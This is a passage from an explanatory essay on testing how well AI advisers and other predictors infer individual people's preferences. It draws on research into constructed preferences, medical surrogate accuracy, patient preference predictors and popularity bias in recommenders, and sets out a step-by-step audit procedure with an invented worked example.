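The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct their preferences when asked, using whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. For example, people may choose A over B but rate B higher when they score each separately. They also respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing. If Mara constructs her preferences this way, a question about Fridays would make her think of her friends and hobbies, a question about salary would make her think of her rent, and neither answer would be the true one.

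A constructed preference still carries some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts can reasonably be said to weakly prefer A. They distinguish this from non-attitudes, which carry no information about values, and from measurement artefacts, such as ratings by someone who didn't read the answer. Genuine preferences tend to stay stable over time and across equivalent wordings, predict behaviour, and fit with the person's related attitudes.

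Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these differences in two datasets of human ratings. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which an annotator had rated the same exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Of these 44 inconsistent cases, they classified 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. The classification depends on the researchers' judgement about whether a prompt gives people anything to have a preference about.

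In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful it would be to answer prompts. For pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 70.8% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 16.7% differed by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. Most people were fairly consistent even here, but the exceptions are large and common enough to matter.

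Ghafouri and colleagues then removed the less consistent annotators from PluriHarms. This changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Annotators who were more consistent than average also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the others did, so the inconsistency was not random noise that would cancel out in a large sample.

This result is less clear than it sounds, because the measure behind it uses an annotator's ratings of different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, rather than repeated answers to the same prompt. It compares the variance of those ratings with that of random groups of the same annotator's ratings. Ratings of 90, 95, 90, 100 and 95 on five privacy prompts will generally look consistent, while ratings of 10, 80, 20, 90 and 30 will look inconsistent, though the annotator may simply think that two of the requests are dangerous and three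 are harmless. Filtering by this measure could remove people who make careful distinctions and keep those who condemn a whole theme.

Small samples may also explain some of the changed verdicts. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Some close verdicts would change with any half of the annotators, so a fair test would also include a randomly chosen half. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering would improve models trained on these ratings.

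Their broader argument still holds despite these problems. They report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, which counts against inattention as the explanation. This matters for preference inference because a tester who asks Mara only once can't know whether she would have answered 30 instead of 80 had the question been worded differently.

### Steady people and steady systems

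Ghafouri and colleagues test whether a person's answers are consistent, whereas the usual test checks whether a system's inferences are. A person whose answers agree probably has a preference to infer, but a system's inferences can be consistent even if the person has no preference.

Suppose a tester puts five wordings of the free-time question to Mara, to another user called Owen, and to the adviser that has to estimate their answers:

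| | Person's own answers | Adviser's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Mara | 76, 85, 80, 79, 80 | 41, 40, 39, 40, 40 |
| Owen | 20, 75, 50, 35, 70 | 41, 40, 39, 40, 40 |

The adviser passes the consistency test for both users. Mara's answers stay within five points of 80, so an estimate of 40 is wrong by far more than her answers vary. Owen's answers average 50 but vary so much that neither 40 nor 60 is clearly wrong. The adviser's mistake with Owen is giving the same definite figure each time for something he hasn't decided. It would serve him better by telling him that his answer changes with the question and helping him think through the choice.

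The objection from constructed preferences therefore applies fully to Owen but hardly at all to Mara. Most people are probably somewhere between them, as the stable share of about 61% in Twin-2K-500 suggests, although many of those questions did not concern values. Instability limits how precise an inference can be, but some inferences are still better than others.

The adviser's influence also matters more if Owen forms his preference while they talk. A confident "You seem to care most about your career" may become one of the considerations he bases that preference on. The adviser's estimate could then become accurate because Owen adopted it. A tester who saw the two agree might credit the adviser with insight, so the tester also needs Owen's answers from before the conversation.

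People who answer consistently can still mislead a tester if they understand the question differently. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can apply their own meaning consistently and score well on a retest. The researchers concede that this problem "cannot be detected through consistency checks alone". Their response to the unstable respondents Converse described can therefore miss the same kind of error as a paraphrase test of a system, or the training for consistent answers that Pres and colleagues propose.

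Yun and colleagues' data probably contain a case of this, in which the model misread the question. One of Schwartz's values is "face", which concerns a person's public image. The coefficient of internal consistency across the three questions on face was 0.78 for both the participants and the model, but the weighted kappa between their answers was only 0.07. The interviews suggest that the answers differed because the model treated remarks about private embarrassment as signs of concern for public reputation. One participant explained that his shame was self-inflicted and had little to do with what others thought of him.

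Asking him the survey questions again or rerunning the model would not have revealed this. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend cognitive interviews, in which people explain how they understood a question, and statistical checks for questions that work differently in different groups. A tester could ask Mara what she counted as free time when she answered 80. If she meant evenings without work messages and the adviser had assumed a shorter working week, they could agree on the number and still disagree about which job she should take.

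## Evidence from medical surrogates and recommender systems

Researchers in two fields have checked predictions of people's preferences on a large scale. In medicine, relatives say what a patient who can no longer communicate would have wanted. In online shops and streaming services, recommender systems predict what a customer will read, watch or buy next.

### How well relatives predict a patient's choices

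A medical surrogate is a person, usually a relative, who makes treatment decisions for a patient who can't make them. Under the usual standard, substituted judgement, surrogates should choose what the patient would have chosen. If Mara were in a coma, her brother would have to set aside his own wishes and work out hers.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, covers 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients in a coma can't say whether a prediction was right, so the studies used 151 hypothetical scenarios. Patients said which treatments they would want, and surrogates separately predicted their answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), by the same researchers, describes a scenario in which a stroke has left the patient in a coma and unable to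 breathe without a machine. Recovery is unlikely, and doctors need to know whether to try to restart the heart if it stops.

Surrogates were right about patients' treatment preferences in 68% of 19,526 comparisons. Patients changing their minds probably explains only part of the errors. In *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013), 86% of 85 older people in Granada, Spain, had the same preferences after 18 months.

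Agreement of this kind can also overstate how much surrogates know about the individual. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* asked 200 pairs about four treatment choices and found 76.5% agreement overall. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between −0.02 and 0.18. The published counts for three of the choices show why. The table compares the surrogates with a rule that always gives the patients' most common answer. Its last column shows how many patients made the less common choice and how many of their surrogates predicted it.

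| Choice | Surrogates correct | Rule correct | Less common choices predicted by surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 1 of 5 |
| Clot-removal procedure or the drug | 87% | 90.5% | 2 of 19 |
| Standard clinical trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% | 9 of 43 |

The rule beats the surrogates on all three choices, but it has an advantage because it uses the patients' own answers to find the majority. It also misses every patient in the last column, while the surrogates found a few of them. In the third choice, surrogates predicted that the patient would join the trial for 21% of those who wanted to and 11% of those who didn't, so they apparently knew a little about the individual patients.

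The 2006 review found that discussing treatment beforehand didn't improve surrogates' accuracy, and neither did letting patients choose their own surrogates. Some individual studies had different results. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs that associated earlier discussion with a 29% increase in accuracy, and a 1997 study in which surrogates predicted better after hearing the patient discuss their values. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites evidence that discussion mainly makes surrogates less likely to answer that they don't know, which would make their answers more definite but not more accurate.

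### Relatives compared with the most common preference

Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000), in *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices*, asked 401 outpatients aged 65 or over about their preferences for four treatments in nine hypothetical illnesses. The surrogates the patients had chosen were no more accurate at predicting these preferences than a rule that predicted the most common preference for everyone.

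In *Predicting Elderly Outpatients’ Life-Sustaining Treatment Preferences over Time*, Houts, Smucker and colleagues (2002) questioned older outpatients and their surrogates three times over two years. This time the rule was more accurate than the surrogates, and adding details such as gender and age didn't change that result. But the majority's preferences shifted over the two years. The rule at first covered 27 combinations of treatment and illness for which the preference was clear enough. By the end, four of these no longer qualified and five new ones did, and all the changes were towards refusing treatment. Houts and colleagues therefore recommend updating such rules periodically. Without updates, a rule would keep making the same predictions after people's preferences had changed.

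Shalowitz and colleagues built their rule in 2007 from published surveys. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise refuse it. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because many of these scenarios were easier. The researchers also had to decide how to apply the rule to scenarios with vague prospects, so the near-tie is more informative than the exact percentages.

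These results fit the statistical case for guessing near the average, but two equally accurate methods can make very different errors. In a national survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75% of 1,311 adults would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule would be right about that 75% and wrong about everyone else. Surrogates who were right about 80% of the majority and 60% of the minority would also be right 75% of the time. A patient who wants treatment would be much better off with those surrogates, although the stroke data suggest that real surrogates are far worse at recognising unusual wishes.

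### Relatives who predict their own wishes

Surrogates often seem to predict what they themselves want for the patient. Marks and Arkes (2008), in *Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions*, used data from seriously ill hospital patients, who were closer to facing these choices than healthy volunteers are. In 144 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogate wrongly predicted whether the patient wanted resuscitation, and 62.5% of these predictions matched what the surrogate wanted for the patient. For the choice between extending life and relieving pain, 88.4% of 294 wrong predictions matched what the surrogate wanted.

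Each choice had two options, so if surrogates' wishes were evenly split and unrelated to their predictions, about half the wrong predictions would match those wishes by chance. The 88.4% match is therefore much stronger evidence of projection than the 62.5% match. But neither figure shows whether the wish or the prediction came first. A surrogate may want pain relief for a patient because they wrongly believe the patient wants it.

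Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) partly avoided this problem in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* by asking 153 people in relationships what they would choose for themselves. Participants predicted that their partner would choose similarly. This can be a sensible guess, since couples may well share values, and it is wrong only where they differ. Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019) likewise note in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* that relatives may rely on a shared background rather than knowledge of the particular patient.

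The closest equivalent in an AI system is the model default, which also comes from the predictor rather than the person. Rewording the question would not reveal either one.

Surrogates can also know a patient's wishes and not follow them. *Decision-Making by Medical Surrogates for End-of-Life Patients*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a survey experiment with imaginary patients. For patients with dementia, participants were more likely to favour overriding a wish for life-extending treatment and giving comfort care. For patients without dementia, they were more likely to favour overriding a wish for comfort care and giving life-extending treatment. The diagnosis affected how they treated a stated wish, much as a group label did in Liu and colleagues' experiment with language models. But these participants may have understood the wish and thought something else was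 better for the patient. An adviser's recommendation can likewise go against Mara's values even when its inference about them is correct, so a tester should record both the inference and the recommendation.

### Predicting from population data

If relatives do no better than a simple rule, a more detailed rule might outperform them. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the patient preference predictor, which Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about their background, health, values and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in various scenarios. A statistical model would learn which characteristics go with which choices. When a patient lost the ability to decide, the doctor would enter the patient's characteristics and receive an estimate, for example that 90% of similar people would refuse antibiotics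 for pneumonia in advanced Alzheimer's disease.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents the first working patient preference predictor based on machine learning. Its developers used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographic details, another on information that medical records are likely to contain, and a third on richer data about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6%.

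The comparison with partners is useful because the model and the partners predicted answers to the same question for the same people. The 70.6% score is harder to interpret because it depends on how many people want resuscitation. If 65% did, predicting yes for everyone would score 65%, and the model would have added less than six points. The demographic model also beat the partners, so personal data weren't necessary to do better than them.

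Critics object that such a predictor fails to respect Mara's autonomy even when it is right, because it treats her as a member of a group and ignores her own reasons. One reply is that surrogates often don't know those reasons either, and that a correct prediction still helps give her the treatment she would have chosen. Patients may also be content with a statistical prediction. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest letting people state in advance whether they want a surrogate or a predictor to decide. This would answer much of the objection, but only for people who make such a statement, and many never do.

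### Predicting from the patient's own writings

In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised patient preference predictor, a language model fine-tuned on data about one patient, such as emails, health records, questionnaires and interviews. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends the proposal against its critics. Earp's team has not yet completed and tested a detailed prototype, so most of the debate concerns what such a system might do.

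Georg Starke and Ralf Jox object that the model might default to the view most common in its original training data even when the patient holds the opposite one. Earp and colleagues reply that the fine-tuning method determines how strongly the patient's own data count, and that researchers should build the system to find out whether this happens. They also cite Park and colleagues' interview agents, whose high score depended only partly on the interviews.

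*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) also supports the criticism. Language models predicted individual people's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney, and showing the models 20 of a person's decisions produced little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions predicted 82.4% of the person's choices when the person had to choose a patient and 76.1% when the person could also remain undecided. The examples therefore contained useful evidence that the language models didn't use. However, the researchers put the examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning might work better. The uniform questions also suited a small network better than years of emails would.

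*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) poses a dilemma for the proposal. If a patient's records contain evidence of what they wanted, doctors and relatives can read it directly, with more of its context. If the records contain no such evidence, the model will still produce a plausible answer, but one based at best on correlations in the population.

The first half of this argument overlooks that many weak cues can together justify an estimate that none of them would justify alone. A relative reading ten years of messages in a hospital corridor could easily miss the pattern those cues form. The second half is harder to answer, because a fluent prediction doesn't show whether it is based on Mara's messages or on what most people want. Earp and colleagues suggest that the system could point to a reason, such as an old email in which the patient said he would never want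 to live in a certain condition. That would help, and relatives could check the email themselves.

Some critics worry that small changes in a prompt would alter the prediction. Earp and colleagues accept that developers would have to test for this, but they add that stable predictions would still need validating. They say this is difficult because a patient who has lost capacity can't confirm a prediction, and neither can one who has died because doctors withheld treatment. Patients who recover may have changed their minds because of the illness.

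They therefore propose testing predictions on people who can still decide, using hypothetical scenarios as in the surrogate studies. Where possible, researchers could also follow people close to losing capacity, comparing predictions from earlier data with what these people say shortly before they lose it and, if they recover, afterwards. This test would be closer to a real decision, but it would still measure what patients say about a future condition, not what they would want once they were in it.

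In a 2025 conference abstract, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, GPT-4 predicted patients' choices between treatments with different features. Its predictions agreed with expected utility theory, a standard account of rational choice, whether it answered as an assistant or as a patient and whether or not it explained its reasoning. This stable pattern may reveal little about individual patients, because the researchers leave open whether GPT-4 can detect differences between them. They also say that it predicts more accurately than caregivers, but they assume that caregivers are right only 50% of the time, below the 68% in the systematic review.

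Better accuracy alone might not persuade families to rely on a predictor. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported the idea. The other five wouldn't use a predictor because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. A common view was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how treatment decisions are made. Some also worried about bias against minority groups, a reasonable concern about any system that learns mainly from the majority.

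### Recommender systems and unusual tastes

Recommender systems have a record of what individuals actually chose, which most surrogate studies lack. Researchers hide some of the books or films in a user's history, have the system recommend items based on the rest, and count how many of the hidden items it recommends. Precision is the share of recommended items that were hidden. A related measure, NDCG, gives more credit for hidden items near the top of the list.

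Recommender systems have a counterpart to guessing the average, called popularity bias, which is the tendency to recommend popular items often and less popular ones rarely or never. To see whom it affects, researchers sort users by the share of popular items in their history. For example, they might count the most-read fifth of all books as popular, then label the fifth of readers with the smallest share of popular books "niche" readers, the fifth with the largest share "bestseller" readers, and the rest readers with diverse tastes. Grouping users by behaviour identifies atypical users more directly than grouping them by age or occupation would.

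In *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2019), Himan Abdollahpouri and colleagues grouped film viewers by their interest in popular films. Many algorithms recommended mostly popular films even to viewers who had shown little interest in them. *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (2025) summarises similar findings for music, films and anime: users with little interest in popular items received less accurate recommendations.

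Naghiaei, Rahmani and Dehghan (2022), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Book Recommendation*, compared nine algorithms with two baselines, one recommending random books and the other recommending the most popular books to everyone. Most of the algorithms showed popularity bias and failed to meet the expectations of niche and diverse readers, even though these readers had longer histories, which gave the algorithms more evidence about them.

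This doesn't prove that the algorithms ignored the evidence. Few other customers have read an obscure book, so a system that learns from similar readers can't infer much from it. A niche reader's next book is also harder to guess because there are so many candidates. But the choice of algorithm also mattered, since two of the nine gave a better combination of accuracy and fairness. More personalisation didn't reliably help, because algorithms that personalised strongly also showed the unfair effects of popularity bias among diverse and bestseller readers.

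Accuracy alone can't show whether a system errs towards popular items, so researchers also measure popularity lift:

popularity lift = (average popularity of recommended items − average popularity of items in the history) / average popularity of items in the history

A shop might recommend the same ten bestsellers to everyone, each read by an average of 10% of its customers. The books in Mara's history have an average readership of 2%, and those in Jonas's, 8%. The lift is (10 − 2)/2, or 4, for Mara and (10 − 8)/8, or 0.25, for Jonas. The list is consistent and suits Jonas fairly well, but is far from what Mara reads. A lift of 0 would mean the recommendations were as popular as her usual books, though they could still be about subjects that bore her.

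Miscalibration partly fills that gap by measuring how far the genre mix in the recommendations departs from the mix in the user's history. *The Impact of Popularity Bias on Fairness and Calibration in Recommendation* (2019) reports both measures separately for men and women. *Potential Factors Leading to Popularity Unfairness in Recommender Systems* (2023) reports that, in film recommendations, the unfairness users experienced was significantly correlated with their interest in particular genres and with how widely the popularity of their chosen films varied.

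A recommender built on a language model could have a second source of popularity bias, because its training text probably mentions famous books far more often than obscure ones. Removing the bias from the shop's sales data would not remove this second source. Researchers could test for it with the same user groups and measures.

Data on real behaviour has a weakness that hypothetical scenarios don't, because people can choose only from what they see. Suppose Mara would click on a book about mountain huts 60% of the time she saw it, and on a celebrity memoir 30% of the time. If the shop shows her the first book 10 times and the memoir 90 times, she will click on the first about 6 times and the memoir about 27 times. A system that counts clicks will infer that she prefers memoirs and show her more of them. The items hidden to test the system come from the same history, so the test will reward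 it for recommending another memoir.

Dividing clicks by the number of times each book appeared gives the correct rates of 60% and 30%. This requires a record of what the shop displayed, and the shop must not have chosen to show a book at moments when Mara was unusually likely to click. The method also can't estimate rates for books she has never seen. Showing some items at random would provide evidence about those, but some of the recommendations would be poor.

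Even a corrected click rate measures only what attracts someone's attention, which may differ from what they want. For example, Mara might open every article about bankers' bonuses but still want Fridays off.

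## A procedure for validating inferred preferences

An auditor should first write down what the system has to get right, because that determines what evidence is needed. As *Item-Mean Surrogates* points out, a study that estimates a population average needs predictions with the right average, but a study of particular people needs predictions that match each person. An adviser that recommends a job to Mara likewise has to predict her own preferences correctly.

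### The order of the checks

The steps below run roughly from cheap to expensive, so an early failure can save the cost of recruiting users.

1. Screen for repeatability with the usual consistency tests. This catches random noise.
2. Collect withheld answers from real users before they see any inference about themselves. Some of them answer the same questions again about four weeks later. Their second answers give the retest ceiling.
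3. Compare the system's error with the errors of three predictions that ignore the individual: the item mean, the average for the user's group, and the model default. This catches systems that have learned nothing useful beyond one of the three. To keep users' own answers out of the averages, *Item-Mean Surrogates* divides the participants into five parts and predicts each part from the other four.
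4. Shuffle the predictions across people, first among all users and then only among users with the same demographic details. If the score hardly falls in the first shuffle, the system isn't telling users apart. If it falls in the first but not in the second, the system knows only their groups.
5. Score atypical users separately and keep the direction of each error. This catches errors that a good average conceals. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example in which 80% of one group and 20% of another prefer an option, and a model reverses the two figures. With groups of equal size, its overall figure of 50% is exactly right.
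6. Run counterfactual user pairs and calculate the response slope. This catches systems that have evidence about a user but don't use it.
7. Once the system is in use, record users' corrections and have it ask when its evidence is thin. This can catch errors about people and situations that the audit didn't cover.

In the third step, the auditor should also check whether personal information brings predictions closer to people's answers. Wu and Bodhwani stress that a model can respond strongly to information about someone without becoming more accurate. If an adviser estimates 40 for Mara without her record and 10 with it, the record has clearly influenced the estimate but has increased the error from 40 points to 70.

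### Which errors each check detects

In the table, "partly" means that the check gives a worse result without identifying the cause, or that the auditor has to look at an additional figure.

| Error | Rewording | Baselines | Shuffle among all users | Shuffle within groups | Atypical users | Counterfactual pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
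| Population average | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Group stereotype | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model default | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Right ranking at the wrong level | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly |

The shuffle among all users misses a group stereotype that is partly accurate. The table leaves out user corrections because they can reveal any of these errors, but only if the user notices the error.

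The last row is easy to overlook. To catch an adviser that is always 15 points too low, the auditor can calculate the average signed error, or fit a straight line that predicts people's answers from the system's estimates. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) includes such a line among its checks on individuals. A perfectly calibrated system would have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, while this adviser has a slope of 1 but an intercept of 15. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a study where 20 people reviewed profiles that a language model had inferred for them. The profiles kept the relative shape of people's self-ratings but had predictable biases.

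### An invented audit

Suppose an auditor tests an adviser on 200 users, who each answer 20 questions about work on a scale from 0 to 100. Sixty of the users answer again four weeks later.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Repeatability (correlation between estimates under two wordings) | 0.98 |
| Adviser's average error | 18 points |
| Item-mean baseline's average error | 17 points |
| Correlation between predicted and actual deviations | 0.12 |
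| The same correlation after shuffling among all users | 0.01 |
| Retest correlation of users' own deviations | 0.60 |
| Response slope | 0.1 |

The repeatability of 0.98 shows that wording has little effect on the estimates. Repeatability would be at least as high if the adviser assigned everybody the average answer to each question, because the averages differ between questions.

The adviser's error is one point larger than the baseline's. To judge whether this could be chance, the auditor should treat the 200 users, not the 4,000 answers, as the sample, because answers from the same person are correlated. If each user's average difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of 5 points across users, the standard error of the mean difference is 5/√200, or 0.35, and the 95% interval is about 0.3 to 1.7 points. The adviser is then probably slightly worse than a rule that uses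 no information about the user.

With a correlation of 0.12, the adviser's predictions account for 1.4% (0.12²) of the variance in people's deviations. If the deviations follow a normal distribution, even ideal rescaling of the predictions would reduce the baseline's error only from 17 points to 16.9.

People's answers are stable enough to predict, so the developer can't blame the adviser's errors on erratic answers. The retest correlation of 0.60 means that about 60% of the variance is stable, so a system that predicted everyone's stable views perfectly would have an average error of about 17 × √0.40, or 11 points. With only 60 people retested, the correlation could be off by perhaps 0.08 in either direction, but that is far too little to explain those errors.

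The correlation fell from 0.12 to 0.01 after shuffling, which shows that the adviser's predictions contain some information about its users, though it may be only their jobs. If the correlation stayed at 0.10 when the auditor swapped predictions only between people with the same demographic details, most of the small signal would come from group membership.

A response slope of 0.1 means that when two otherwise identical users state preferences 60 points apart, the adviser's estimates differ by 6. The adviser might return 43 for Mara and 37 for Lena and recommend the better-paid job to both. Each user's description states her preference plainly, so the adviser must be neglecting evidence it has.

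The adviser therefore fails, despite its excellent repeatability. Longer records are unlikely to help much while it gives little weight to users' plain statements. Asking users what they want wouldn't help much either, because it would give their answers little weight too. The developer should fix this fault first and then repeat the audit. If the slope rose to 0.9 but the correlation stayed at 0.12, the likely explanation would be that the records contain little information about these preferences, and asking users would be the right remedy.

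### Good predictions and the wrong value

If a later version of the adviser reaches a correlation of 0.50, it predicts users' answers fairly well but may still be wrong about what they value. Wu and Bodhwani discuss this problem for systems that summarise many choices with a few inferred components. They call predictive fit "necessary but not sufficient" for interpreting a component as a stable value or a real group of people, because a component can predict choices without corresponding to either.

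They also recommend refitting the model on different random samples of the data to see whether a component, such as one the developer has labelled "values free time", reappears. The component should predict answers to new questions, for instance about holidays, and improve predictions already based on a job title or a few earlier answers. Finally, the auditor should ask people whether the label is right, because the component might track something else, such as an interest in start-ups.

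Predictions can also be right only under present conditions. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* notes that a simulator could predict every observed outcome perfectly and still be arbitrarily wrong about what would happen under a different treatment. For instance, an adviser that wrongly infers from Mara's late Fridays that she loves her work may predict them correctly until she changes jobs. Some of the withheld questions should therefore be about situations unlike those in the record.

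### How many human answers remain necessary

A developer might hope to question fewer people and have the system predict the remaining answers. Wang and colleagues, who studied when digital twins can reduce human measurement, define a condition for this called statistical substitutability. Predictions can substitute for some of the human answers if a smaller human sample combined with predictions gives a valid estimate at least as precise as the full human sample would. The definition applies to one quantity at a time, such as a population average or the effect of an experiment.

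Prediction-powered inference uses real answers to correct the predictions. Suppose an adviser's predictions for 10,000 users average 46. Among 200 users who also answered the question, the predictions average 45 and the answers 40. The predictions are 5 points too high for these people, so the corrected average for all users is 46 − 5, or 41. This removes the bias as long as the 200 are representative of the 10,000. A refined version gives weak predictions less weight.

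The correction makes the estimate more precise only if the predictions track differences between people. Even unlimited predictions can replace at most a share of the human answers equal to the square of their correlation with those answers. Replacing 10% therefore requires a correlation of at least about 0.316. The highest correlation in Wang and colleagues' 12 experiments was 0.260. For each experiment, they simulated 500 studies that had collected only 90% of their planned answers, and the twins' predictions never made up the missing 10%.

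Wang and colleagues also tested how far American Democrats and Republicans overestimate each other's hostility, a more favourable case because party membership is directly relevant. The best of six models, GPT-5.4, reached an average correlation of 0.222, and the largest reduction in variance was 6.9%. Human answers were much better at correcting the averages. With 500 of them, GPT-4.1-mini's average distance from the original study's results fell from 46.6 points to 3.5. But human answers can't supply information about individuals that the predictions lack.

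If the invented adviser's correlation on one question were 0.12, its predictions could replace at most 1.4% of the human answers. The auditor could question 198 people instead of 200, but would then need predictions for another 450 people. Even a system that predicted everyone's stable views perfectly would have a squared correlation of 0.60, so more than 80 of the 200 people would still have to answer.

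Generating more predictions does not solve this problem. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) warns that a large number of synthetic answers can make a systematically biased estimate look precise. The paper measures a model's worth by the number of real respondents the model effectively represents.

These savings apply only to population quantities. An auditor checking whether the adviser is right about individuals can't use its predictions in place of their answers, because the audit is testing those predictions. The correction for averages doesn't help Mara either, since subtracting 5 points from everyone's estimate would move hers from 45 to 40, further from her true value of 80.

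### Asking when the evidence is thin

Even a system that passes the audit will have little information about some users. With only the Sunday complaint as evidence, the adviser had about a 44% chance of being wrong if it recommended the better-paid job to Mara. With sixteen independent cues that average 80, the chance that her value is below 50 is about 1 in 2,000. The adviser should ask her in the first case and can reasonably recommend a job in the second. If it can't ask, it can set out both options without recommending either.

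An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, propose that a home assistant should consider where its uncertainty comes from. If a prediction rests mainly on data about other people, the assistant should ask about the user's general preference. If it knows the general preference but not the present situation, it should ask about the situation. Someone like Owen, whose answers keep changing, may have no stable preference, in which case the assistant should stop asking unless the consequences are serious. They don't test these proposals on users in the paper.

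There is some evidence that people want assistants to behave like this. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) showed annotators 500 conversations in five languages and had them choose between possible replies. When the user's preference was clear, 90.4% of choices favoured acting on it. When it was uncertain, only 8.5% did, and 82% favoured asking, checking whether the preference still held, or offering alternatives.

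When a stored preference was uncertain, the eight models that Dey and colleagues tested still acted mainly on that preference in 59% of their replies. In such cases, they picked a suitable reply 82.4% of the time when given four to choose from, but took a suitable approach only 36.9% of the time when they wrote their own. An auditor should therefore test the replies a system writes, because a multiple-choice test would greatly overstate how well it handles uncertainty. The conversations were simulated, so the rates for real users may differ.

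Developers can also require an agent to ask the user. *AcCoRD* (2026) describes an instruction under which an agent must state at every step whether it is uncertain about a relevant preference and, if so, contact the user before doing anything else. This rule is weak because it relies on the agent's own report. An adviser that returns 40 for Mara every time may report no uncertainty. A safer rule would depend on the evidence, for example by requiring a question whenever the record contains no direct statement about the preference.

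The auditor should report both how often a system asks the user and its error when it doesn't ask. Otherwise, a system could achieve a very low error by asking about everything, which would leave users to do most of its work.

Users can correct an inference more easily if they see where it came from. An and colleagues suggest explanations such as "This suggestion is currently based mostly on patterns from other users", with quick replies such as "not true for me". A lack of corrections is still weak evidence of accuracy, because users overlook errors and tend to accept vague descriptions of themselves as accurate (the Barnum effect). The developer should therefore regularly ask a random sample of users to state their preferences before showing them what the system inferred.

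### Obstacles to a sound audit

Collecting the answers is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. The hypothetical audit needs 4,000 first answers and 1,200 repeated ones, which would take about 14 hours in total at ten seconds each. Recruiting users who already have a long history with the system is likely to be more expensive, and an audit of questions about work provides little evidence about medical or financial preferences.

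Privacy is a harder problem because the system makes its predictions from real personal records, but the auditor doesn't need to read them. The shuffles and the comparisons with averages require only a code for each user, the predictions, the answers and a few group labels. Wu and Bodhwani recommend keeping data on individual respondents where access, privacy and licensing permit. In a small group, even a list of answers might identify someone, so the developer may have to calculate some results internally and let the auditor check the method.

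People who volunteer for an audit may have more typical preferences than users as a whole. If 5% of users have very atypical preferences, a random sample of 200 should include about 10 of them. If they are half as likely as others to volunteer, a sample of 200 volunteers will include about 5, too few to score separately. Weighting can adjust their influence on the average but can't make 5 people represent a varied minority, so the auditor should recruit more of them. Some volunteers may also be AI agents. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that these agents can complete online surveys and get past common attention checks. If the agents' answers are close to the average, they will make a system that projects average preferences onto users look better than it is.

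Preferences also change. Mara may value her Fridays less after she takes on a mortgage, and an audit from the previous year would not show whether the adviser has noticed. Dey and colleagues found that models still acted mainly on the old preference in 52% of replies when newer evidence had replaced it. The auditor should record the date of every answer, repeat the audit with new answers, and include users whose circumstances have recently changed.

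Finally, developers may tune a system to the audit. In the earlier comparison on SocSci210, a fine-tuned model did far better on the studies in its training data than on new ones. A developer could also train an adviser to follow sentences like "I value free time", which would raise its response slope without improving its inferences from ordinary conversation. The auditor should keep some questions and users secret and replace them after each audit. Wang and colleagues add that human answers used to choose or adjust a system count toward the data it required, and that researchers should report them separately from those used in the final test.

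### When no individual ground truth exists

Sometimes nobody can supply the right answers. A new product has no users yet, and a patient in a coma can't say what they want. An auditor can still look for signs that the system isn't using information about the individual.

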